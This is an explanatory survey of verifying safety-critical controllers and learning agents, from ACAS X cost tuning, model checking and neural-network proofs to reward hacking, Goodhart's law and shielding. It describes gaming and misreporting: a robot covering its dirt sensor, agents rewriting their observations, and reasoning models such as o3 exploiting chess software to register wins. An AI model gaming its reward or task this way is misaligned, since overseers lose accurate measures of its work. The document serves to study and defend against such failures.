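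| 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | Repeated tuning to allow crossings only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer |

An infinite penalty works as a rule because no reduction in collision risk can outweigh it. By using one, the designers turned their initial preference against reversals into a partial ban. A second reversal might have prevented a collision in some encounters, but the designers accepted that possibility so that pilots would trust the system's advice.

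The final version cut collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS. It strengthened its advice 6% more often, because it now tended to begin with the mildest advice that seemed safe.

Changing the cost function could not easily fix every fault. In an earlier round of tests, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways. They had not included such approaches in the model, so the optimisation treated two aircraft on normal landing paths as a possible conflict. The team later optimised a separate table for this procedure.

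### Model checking the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied probabilistic model checking to a reconstruction of the 2011 design, because they had no access to the current one. In their model, which had 4.8 million states, a pilot who receives a first alert starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, instead of after exactly five seconds. The model checker PRISM could load a simplified version of the model but not analyse it in the time they allowed, so they wrote their own checker.

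They first computed the probability of a near-collision, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft pass. In the worst starting state, it was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always reacts immediately, it falls to about 2 in 100 million. Almost all the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all, and their behaviour is part of the environment assumption φ, not the table.

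The checker also produced examples of failures that can occur even when the pilot is attentive. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing steeply, on course to pass well above the intruder. The intruder then starts to climb faster, the system advises a descent, and at that moment the intruder's climb begins to slow. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failures needed such precise timing.

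Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's second question was whether the system could stay silent when the chance of a near-collision was above 10%. They found that it could, and that it is certain to do so if both aircraft are level, less than 100 ft apart in altitude and within about 12 seconds of passing. The probability of reaching this situation from the starting states is at most 0.3%. They trace the silence to the controller's penalties. An alert adds a penalty of 0.01 even when it has little chance of helping, so at some point staying silent has the lower expected penalty. But the pilot's display then shows "clear of conflict", which is misleading just before a collision.

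The third question concerned split advisories, in which the system gives an alert, withdraws it and gives another. In one run it advised a climb for two seconds, declared the conflict over, and a second later advised a descent. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the costs encourage this. A direct reversal has a cost of 0.01. Withdrawing the alert for one second brings a reward of 0.0001 and a new alert has a cost of 0.01, so the split has a slightly lower total cost of 0.0099, although it confuses the pilot at least as much. The intruder also changed its vertical speed during that run, so the costs may not be the whole explanation.

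Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's most surprising result was that refining the grid made the advice less safe. They had expected the opposite, because a finer grid describes the aircraft more accurately. They kept the costs fixed and computed new tables with two to five times as many steps in altitude and vertical speed. The new tables achieved a lower total cost by giving fewer alerts, but they allowed significantly more near-collisions than the original table when both were checked on the same fine grid. The costs had produced an acceptable balance between alerts and near-collisions only with a coarse grid, and optimising them more closely upset that balance.

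Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore suggest choosing the desired performance before the costs. An expert sets acceptable rates for events such as near-collisions, alerts and reversals. An algorithm then tries different costs until it finds a table that meets all the targets or proves that no such table exists. On a grid with twice as many steps, it found a table that reduced the probability of a near-collision from 4.85 to 4.19 in 10,000, with about the same number of alerts. When checked on a still finer grid, the new table again had fewer near-collisions than the original, but slightly more alerts and reversals.

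The probabilities depend on the grid. For the original table, the average probability of a near-collision was 4.85 in 10,000 on the first of these grids and 2.90 in 10,000 on the finer one. A simulation of nearly 39 million encounters without any grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The checker overestimated the risk here, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou do not claim that it always will. All three figures describe encounters chosen to be dangerous rather than ordinary flights.

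In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues developed a similar method that computes the probability of an event and the most likely sequence of states leading to it.

### Proving which advice is safe

Model checking gives probabilities for one table. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and their colleagues instead proved when a piece of advice is safe, whatever table it comes from. They worked with the ACAS X developers on a version called run 13 and considered it infeasible to directly verify every point in its two tables, which contain about 700,000 and 38 million points.

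For each kind of advice, they worked out a safe region. This is the set of positions and speeds from which no near-collision can occur if the pilot follows the advice. Suppose the aircraft has vertical speed v, the advised speed is u, and the pilot accelerates upwards at rate a. After t seconds the aircraft has risen by

> vt + at²/2, until it reaches the advised speed, and
>
> ut − (u − v)²/2a after that.

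For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot immediately follows the advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft per second). Accelerating at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft reaches this speed after 3.1 seconds, having risen 39 ft. After 5.6 seconds it has risen 100 ft. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder needs more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 ft horizontally. Climbing harder only increases the separation.

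Jeannin and colleagues then wrote a model of the encounter as a loop with three steps:

1. The system keeps its advice or replaces it with advice whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advice.
3. Both aircraft move for some time, as described by differential equations.

A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera shows that if the intruder starts in the safe region, no near-collision occurs however often the loop repeats. This holds because an intruder in the safe region stays there while the pilot complies, and the system may switch only to advice that is also safe. The theorem covers continuous motion and every permitted choice by the pilot, so it needs neither a grid nor probabilities.

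The first definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but is hard to evaluate. The researchers therefore wrote a second definition that uses only inequalities about the present position and speed, and proved the two equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses the two definitions to show how a safety proof for one form of a model can carry over to another. The 2026 paper stresses that every version of the result depends on how the safe region is defined.

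The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The full model allows the pilot five seconds to respond to a first alert, during which the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way. No theorem can guarantee safety from every starting point, since two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them.

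Jeannin and colleagues next compared the advice at the table's grid points with the safe regions. They found parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advice could lead to a near-collision, and reported these to the developers. Advice that fell outside the safe regions was not always dangerous, because the first safe regions required advice to stay safe if followed forever, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later.

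In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore added regions for advice that is safe as long as the system can still correct it in time. Some of ACAS X's advice conflicted with their safety theorem, and the new regions exposed further unexpected behaviour. But a conflict is not necessarily a programming error because, as Jeannin and colleagues point out, ACAS X has to trade safety against interruptions to pilots. Unsafe advice may be optimal under the system's cost function if the dangerous outcome is unlikely enough. Developers can use the proof to find where this happens, but they have to decide whether the trade is acceptable.

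The comparison also does not prove that ACAS X gives safe advice in flight. The system interpolates between grid points, and safe advice at the surrounding points does not by itself guarantee that the interpolated advice is safe. The comparison also excluded the corrections that the system makes in flight, such as those made when the ground is near. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses show about real encounters. They treat the encounter as a game that includes the intruder's decisions.

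### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built a prototype controller that used neural networks instead of a large table. A network takes a few numbers describing the state of the encounter and returns a score for each possible piece of advice. Unlike a table, it has no entries to inspect one by one.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a program that can prove statements about such a network for every input in a given range. Most of the network is easy to analyse because it consists of weighted sums. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) applied to each sum, max(0, x), is harder because it has two cases: it is either "on" and passes its input through, or "off" and returns zero. A solver that tries every combination has twice as many cases to check for each additional ReLU. *Toward Scalable Verification for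 Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle.

Reluplex avoids most of the cases by postponing them. A two-unit network is enough to see how. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let the units compute p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and let the output be p + q. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the solver looks for a counterexample, say an output of 1.5:

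1. It first ignores the link between x and the two units, and finds x = 0, p = 1.5, q = 0.
2. This violates p = max(0, x), so it tries to repair the values, which breaks another condition.
3. If repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.
4. If x ≥ 0, then p = x and q must be 0. The output is x, which is at most 1. The other case works in the same way.

No counterexample exists, so the property holds. The solver needed to check only two cases instead of four, because settling the first unit also settled the second. In a large network, this can greatly reduce the computation required. Katz and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu prototype and reported that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

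*DeepSafe* (2017), which uses the same solver to check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's answer, calls the procedure sound and complete, meaning that in principle it proves every true property and no false ones. However, the Reluplex program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Because of rounding errors, the algorithm's guarantee does not fully apply to the program, as with the solvers of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz.

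A proof of this kind also covers only a single output. It might establish that the network never recommends a manoeuvre when the intruder is far away, but not that a flight is safe, because safety depends on what the aircraft do next and on the advice that follows. The fault in the ten reversals in 21 seconds lies in the sequence of advice. Checking each piece separately could reveal nothing wrong, since a climb may be reasonable at one moment and a descent two seconds later.

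To cover a whole flight, a verifier has to follow the closed loop of network, pilot and aircraft. One method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and finds all the advice the network could give within that set. It then calculates where the aircraft could be one second later, and repeats this until the aircraft have passed each other. Each step usually has to overestimate the set slightly, so after many steps the analysis may report collisions that could never happen. Cleaveland and colleagues cite work that applies reachability analysis to collision-avoidance networks. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model checking also covers the closed loop, but for a table instead of a network, and the KeYmaera proof covers it for a rule about safe advice.

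Research has since moved towards other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique has potential for real networks. However, collision avoidance was an unusually favourable case because its inputs are a few physical quantities, so "the intruder is far away" can be written as a simple inequality. For a network that receives camera images, an engineer would first need a formula that defines which images show a distant aircraft.

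### What has to be checked again

Every change to the costs produces a different table and can introduce new faults. The ACAS X team repeated all its simulations after each of the nine rounds. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou add that changes to the model or the grid also require new costs, as their experiment with finer grids showed.

The three kinds of proof differ in how much of this work they save. Probabilities from model checking describe one table and no longer hold when that table changes. A Reluplex result applies to one set of network weights, so developers who train a new network on the new table must verify it from scratch. The theorem about safe regions still holds because it does not depend on the costs. It covers every controller that gives only safe advice, so developers only have to compare the regions with the new table. Jeannin and colleagues also kept quantities such as the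 pilot's response time and acceleration as symbols in their formulas, so engineers can change these values without proving the theorem again.

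## A cleaning robot and other agents that maximise the wrong score

The ACAS X team had to search for unwanted optima in tables with millions of entries, but in a small enough example, every optimum can be worked out by hand. One is the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again, which Russell and colleagues take from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Their remedy is to reward a clean floor instead of the amount of dirt collected.

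### Three rewards for one robot

Suppose three units of dirt lie on the floor. At each step the robot can collect one unit, empty its bin onto the floor, or wait. The state is the number of units on the floor, from 0 to 3, and the rest are in the bin. Every action succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose first that the reward is +1 for each unit collected and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it then empties its bin and starts again, it collects the same rewards every four steps. Discounting makes each round worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times the one before, so the total is 2.71/(1 − 0.6561) = 7.88. The loop beats stopping at any discount factor above zero, because every extra round adds reward.

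The remedy is to change the reward to −1 for each unit of dirt left on the floor after each step. Cleaning then earns −2 in the first step, 0.9 × −1 in the second and nothing after that, so its value is −2.9. No policy can do better, because none removes dirt faster, so the remedy works. The loop's value falls to −14.79, and waiting forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30.

A real robot, however, needs some way to measure the dirt. In a third version, a sensor counts the units of dirt on the floor, and the reward is −1 for each unit it reports. While the sensor works, this reward is the same as the second one. But suppose the robot can cover the sensor in its first step, and a covered sensor reports zero. Covering the sensor is then worth 0, which is higher than −2.9, even if the floor stays dirty.

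| Policy | +1 per unit collected | −1 per unit on the floor | −1 per unit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Clean, then stop | 2.71 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Collect and dump forever | 7.88 | −14.79 | −14.79 |
| Cover the sensor, then wait | 0 | −30 | 0 |

### Checking each optimum

An engineer could look for these faults with a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM. Suppose the requirement is that the floor eventually stays clean, written ◊□clean in temporal logic. The engineer first solves the MDP and deletes every suboptimal action. The checker then looks for groups of states that the robot can never leave. The probability of ◊□clean is the probability that the robot reaches one of these groups in which every state is clean.

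With the first reward, the robot cycles through all four states, only one of which is clean, so the probability is 0. With the second, it reaches the clean state and stays there, so the probability is 1. With the third, every action scores 0 once the sensor is covered, so many policies are tied for best. Only some of these policies clean the floor. The checker can compute the lowest probability over all of them, which is 0.

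The engineer has to word the requirement carefully. The robot that collects and dumps dirt satisfies ◊clean, "the floor is clean at some point", after three steps. It also satisfies □◊clean, "the floor is always clean again later". If the engineer defines "clean" as "the sensor reports zero", the robot that covers its sensor satisfies ◊□clean, "from some point on, the floor stays clean", with probability 1.

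The engineer must take the same care with the model. If it leaves out the covering action, the third reward also passes with probability 1, and the result is correct for that model. Including the action may still not be enough if the model contains too little dirt. Suppose the cover takes effect one step late, so the sensor still reports the dirt once. With three units on the floor, covering is worth −3 and cleaning −2.9, so the robot cleans and the check succeeds. With four units, covering is worth −4 and cleaning −5.61, so the robot covers the sensor. A model checker searches every state and action in its model, but the result does not extend to a larger room or an additional action.

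### Unforeseen maxima

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls optima like the covered sensor "unforeseen maxima", and *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a designer comes to overlook one. Let U be the stated utility function and V what the designer values.

1. The designer thinks of several options and finds that option x has the highest U.
2. Option x also has a high V, so the designer concludes that an agent which maximises U will do good things.
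3. The agent searches a larger set of options. It contains an option y with a higher U than x and a much lower V.

Yudkowsky's main example is a proposal the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference in 2009. Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, meaning how much shorter its description of the data becomes as it learns. He expected this to lead to science and art, which find patterns in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long strings of ones or zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted data look random and cannot be compressed until the key is revealed, when they shrink to almost nothing. The device can repeat this forever, each time yielding a larger gain than a scientific discovery would.

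The three steps show that the designer's reasoning in the first two is not enough, but they do not show that a bad option y always exists. The robot that cannot cover its sensor has no such option. Yudkowsky gives further reasons to expect a bad option. People tend to think of normal options that they like, so they overlook strange and bad ones. When a designer forbids one bad option, the option with the next-highest score is often a close variant of it.

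A designer who keeps the cleaning robot's first reward might add a penalty of 3 for emptying the bin onto the floor. With three units of dirt, another round earns 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44, which is less than the penalty, so the robot stops. With four units, another round earns 3.10, so the robot starts emptying the bin again. The ACAS X team faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when it tuned the system's costs.

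Yudkowsky lists several partial remedies. A designer could restrict the agent to options that people have approved, give it a limited task, have it imitate a person, or have it accept a good enough score without searching for the highest. He considers none of them sufficient alone.

### Defining utility on a learned model

Covering the sensor increases the robot's reward because the reward depends on what the robot observes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the general problem using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that an agent rewarded through its observations will use the box once it is confident that the box exists.

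*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. A cleaning robot of this kind would have learned that covering the sensor changes the reading but not the dirt. Its model would predict three units of dirt even with the sensor covered, so covering would be worth −30 and cleaning −2.9.

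One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent also has a reason to keep observing. The agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it used the delusion box to overwrite its observations, it could only guess at random and would average 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

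The approach has several limits:

- Hibbard demonstrates it with two examples and does not prove it for a class of agents.
- The designer has to describe "dirt" before the agent has learned its model, and the agent must then find the part of the model that fits the description. There may be none, or the wrong part may fit. If the agent matches "dirt" to the sensor's reading, the original problem returns.
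- The incentive to keep observing exists only in an environment with some randomness. Once an agent has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world, it can predict everything without looking.

Hibbard also proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. Under these conditions, an agent keeps a bad utility function as reliably as a good one.

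Hibbard's later paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, considers an agent that learns what each person values and maximises the average satisfaction of those values. Such an agent could raise its score by changing people to make them easier to satisfy, so Hibbard has it judge future events by the values people held when it was created. It could also gain by creating new people who are easily pleased, so the average covers only people on a list from when the agent was created. These corrections remove two known unwanted optima but do not show that no others remain.

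### Proxies that leave something out

Designers seldom list everything they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when such an omission must do harm. In their model the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. The person gives the agent a proxy utility function to maximise, which counts fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it counts.

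Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the agent will eventually drive utility to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy of the kind described exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, this condition means that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad.

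The condition fails if a person would always accept one more unit of one attribute for one less of another, and resources allow that exchange. The agent could then trade one attribute for the other forever without any loss. The condition holds in the more common case where each additional unit of an attribute is worth less and takes more resources, and where neither its value nor the resources it takes depend on the other attributes.

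Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the system starts with little of either, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the agent moves resources evenly:

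| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early changes help, so the proxy would look good in a short trial. Most of the harm comes late. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 while utility falls by 1.86. The loss stops there because the proxy can't go any higher under the limit on the sum of squares.

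If the agent can hold the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable proxy is safe, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave alone many things that nobody has listed. They also propose that people revise the proxy as the world changes, which requires that the agent not prevent them from doing so.

The theorem covers every method of optimising a large class of proxies, but only proxies that omit something. It does not cover the cleaning robot's first reward, which is faulty because it counts the same dirt repeatedly.

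### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls any proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower its true score.

They use a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The reward for each room appears in that order:

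| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | one omitted room never outweighs a counted room |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together |

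These answers assume that the robot does not choose at random which rooms to clean. If it can, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is essentially geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.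 Random policies fill a region with volume, so if two rewards point in different directions, some small step inside the region raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem holds for every finite MDP. It also holds if the agent uses only policies that come close to the highest proxy score, because these policies still fill a small volume. But with a finite list of policies, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that does not copy its ranking.

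A verifier should not take "hackable" to mean that hacking is likely. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy misranks, including pairs that no training process would come across. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also treats underrating a good policy the same as overrating a bad one. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot's failure to find that policy is not a concern.

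*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary use. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The robot with the sensor shows how little this correlation can guarantee. If the base policy is to clean and then stop, the robot never covers the sensor, so the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly. But an optimal policy for the proxy is to cover the sensor and wait, which has a true value of −30, compared with −2.9 for the base policy.

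A proxy can pass this test without ranking all policies correctly, so positive results are possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the optimal policy for a repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward.

### Whether anyone can stop in time

If optimising a proxy helps at first and harms later, as in the recommendation example, a designer could stop before the harm begins. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can know in advance when to stop. The title refers to Goodhart's law, usually phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

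The argument treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If true values have heavier tails than errors, meaning that they vary more widely at the extremes, the candidates with the very highest scores are mostly good. If errors have the heavier tails, the top scores are mostly error, and further selection becomes useless or, in the worst case, harmful. To tell which case applies, a designer would have to know how the errors are distributed. That requires a mathematical statement of the true goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

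Experiments give this some support. Skalse et al. cite work by Ibarz et al. and Pan et al. in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then collapsed without warning.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under one condition a designer can stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall. They use the same geometry, with policies as points and rewards as directions. An optimiser first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches the edge of the region of possible policies, it has to move along the edge, which may lower the true reward.

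The designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the optimiser's path is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward keeps rising as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The optimiser can therefore monitor only the proxy and stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops once progress is less than half as fast as it could be without constraints.

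Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule has to be safe for every reward within the angle θ, so it often stops too soon. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The two papers are compatible, because Karwowski and colleagues assume the bound that Maier and colleagues say is unavailable. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may prevent nothing in the worst case. The dispute is about whether people can find a reliable bound without writing down the true goal.

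Maier and colleagues overstate their case here. People can judge particular outcomes without having a formula for what they want, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements to estimate the angle. The results on tails also come from particular families of probability distributions, so Maier and colleagues can claim only that the harmful regime is a plausible default.

Expert judgements, however, cover only the behaviour that experts have seen. If inspectors compare the robot's sensor with the floor on a thousand ordinary days and find perfect agreement, they will estimate an angle of zero. That estimate permits unlimited optimisation, including the policy of covering the sensor. It is least reliable for the unfamiliar behaviour that a strong optimiser is likely to find.

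### Evidence from language models

Evidence from language models comes from both training and use. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against a learned reward, then scored the results with the "gold standard" reward used to train the learned one. The gold standard score rose and then fell. It fell less steeply when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data.

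Other evidence comes from trained models working on a task. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. When the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

Cheating of this kind also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. Suppose a model completes four of ten tasks honestly and cheats on four others. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluators count cheating as failure, and 80% if they count it as success.

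### Why a training reward is not the agent's utility function

The evidence does not show that these models, like the cleaning robot, maximise a badly chosen utility function. The chess experiment took place after training, when no reward was changing the models. The cleaning robot's utility function is written down, and a solver computes the best policy for it. A language model instead gets its policy from a training program, which lets the model act, scores the results and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is part of the training program, and the finished model need not contain any version of it.

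Maier and colleagues list three reasons why a trained model will almost certainly miss the optimum of its training objective, even if the objective is exactly right:

- The model may be too small or have the wrong structure to represent the best policy.
- Training uses a limited set of situations, which differ from those the model meets later.
- The training algorithm stops before it has found the best available setting of the model's numbers.

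The second has the largest consequences for an agent's goals. Suppose a company trains cleaning robots in rooms where nothing can cover their dirt sensors. One robot learns to remove dirt, and another learns to make the sensor reading fall to zero. They behave identically and earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them. In a house with a loose cloth, the robot that learned to remove dirt cleans the floor, while the other may cover its sensor. Maier and colleagues give the real example of a vision model that had learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail to recognise them elsewhere.

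A trained agent can therefore behave better or worse than the optimum of its reward, because it may never discover an unwanted optimum, or may behave badly even though the reward has none. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then validating the policy itself before deployment. A model checker can obtain a result about the behaviour of the robot with a solver by examining the optimum of the written reward, but for a trained robot it has to examine the policy that training produced.

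## Agents that learn: checking again after each change, and blocking unsafe actions

An agent may keep learning after its policy has been verified. The proof shows that every sequence of actions the agent can take satisfies the requirement. Learning changes which sequences are possible, and a single new one can break the requirement. Developers can check the agent again after each change, or leave the learner unverified and block any action that would break a rule.

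### Changing a verified plan

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) checks agents again after each change. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon considers this law too general to test and replaces it with specific properties, such as "Never delete a user's file". Her agents' plans are finite automata. Each state permits certain actions, and conditional transitions connect the states.

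Her example is a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. The far rover collects samples and passes them to the second rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. Gordon combines the three plans into one joint plan and uses a model checker to confirm two properties:

- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. This is an invariance property, □¬p, which forbids something at every moment.
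- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. This is a response property, □(p ⇒ ◊q), in which a trigger p requires a later response q.

The machines then start work and adapt their plans to events. After each change, one of them checks the joint plan again. If the check fails, they try a different change or repair the plan. But Gordon proves that some changes need no new check:

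| Change to a plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or narrow its condition | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition between transitions out of one state, without making any new state or action reachable | preserved | not guaranteed |
| Add a transition, or widen its condition | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes the action "transmit". The new plan allows only sequences that the old plan allowed. All of those satisfied the property, so the remaining ones do too. This argument works for any property in temporal logic.

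It works even if the lander deletes the step that leads to a required response, because Gordon counts only infinite sequences, so a run that gets stuck after the trigger is not a violation. After enough deletions, a plan may have no infinite sequences left and so satisfy every property while being useless. Gordon notes that the learner must check for this separately.

Moving a condition can break a response property. Suppose the property requires every action a to lead eventually to an action d, and a takes the agent to a state from which d always follows. If learning redirects a so that the agent stays in its current state, no new action becomes possible, and every invariance property still holds. But the agent can now repeat a forever and never reach d.

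These are small class results. For a given kind of change and property, they have the form

> for every plan S and every property P: if S satisfies P, then the changed plan satisfies P.

They cover plans that nobody has written yet, but they only preserve P, even if P wasn't worth having. They also apply to few kinds of change. If each agent keeps a separate plan and the check applies to the combination, only deleting and narrowing remain exempt. Ordinary learning seldom consists of just those two changes. An agent that comes to prefer a different action in some state drops one action and adds another, and an update to a neural network can do this in many states at once.

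### The cost of checking again

For the remaining changes, Gordon wrote faster checks that cover only the part of the plan that changed. Suppose learning widens a condition, so that a new action can also cause an existing transition. For an invariance property, the check only needs to test whether the new action is forbidden, since every later state was already reachable. For a response property, the check rejects the new action if it is a trigger (an action that requires a response), or if the transition previously supplied the response and the new action does not.

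Gordon tested this on random plans for three agents. With 45 states per agent, the joint plan has 91,125 states. These are averages over 30 runs:

| Property | Full check | Fast check | False alarms from the fast check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | none |
| Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | half of its verdicts |

The fast check never passes a change that breaks the property. But for response properties, its false alarms rose from a third of verdicts when each agent had 25 states to half when each had 45, so it may reject many useful changes to larger plans. Gordon replies that an agent could try a long series of changes in the time one full check takes.

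The figures for response properties correspond to a speed-up of nearly half a billion times, but this overstates the fast check's advantage because the two checks do different amounts of work. The full check lists every violation, on average 12,553 per run, and starts another search for each one, while the fast check gives a single verdict. In Gordon's runs with another kind of change, no violations arose, and a full check of a response property took 0.77 seconds.

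### Computing a shield

An agent can also learn without new checks if a verified plan allows several actions in each state. Choosing one of them only removes possibilities, as deleting a transition does. A shield uses this by permitting every action that is safe under a given rule and letting the learner choose among them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error.

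To compute a shield, an engineer needs a rule written in temporal logic and an abstract model, which roughly describes how the environment can respond. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres as an example. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, or none if it is closed. The learner opens and closes the valve and tries to reduce energy use, which depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The rule is that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

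The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and the environment:

1. Combine the rule and the model into one set of game states. The tank has 602. In each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent then picks an action.
2. Mark every state in which the agent has broken the rule as lost.
3. Also mark a state as lost if the environment has a move after which every action leads to a lost state. Repeat until no more states qualify.
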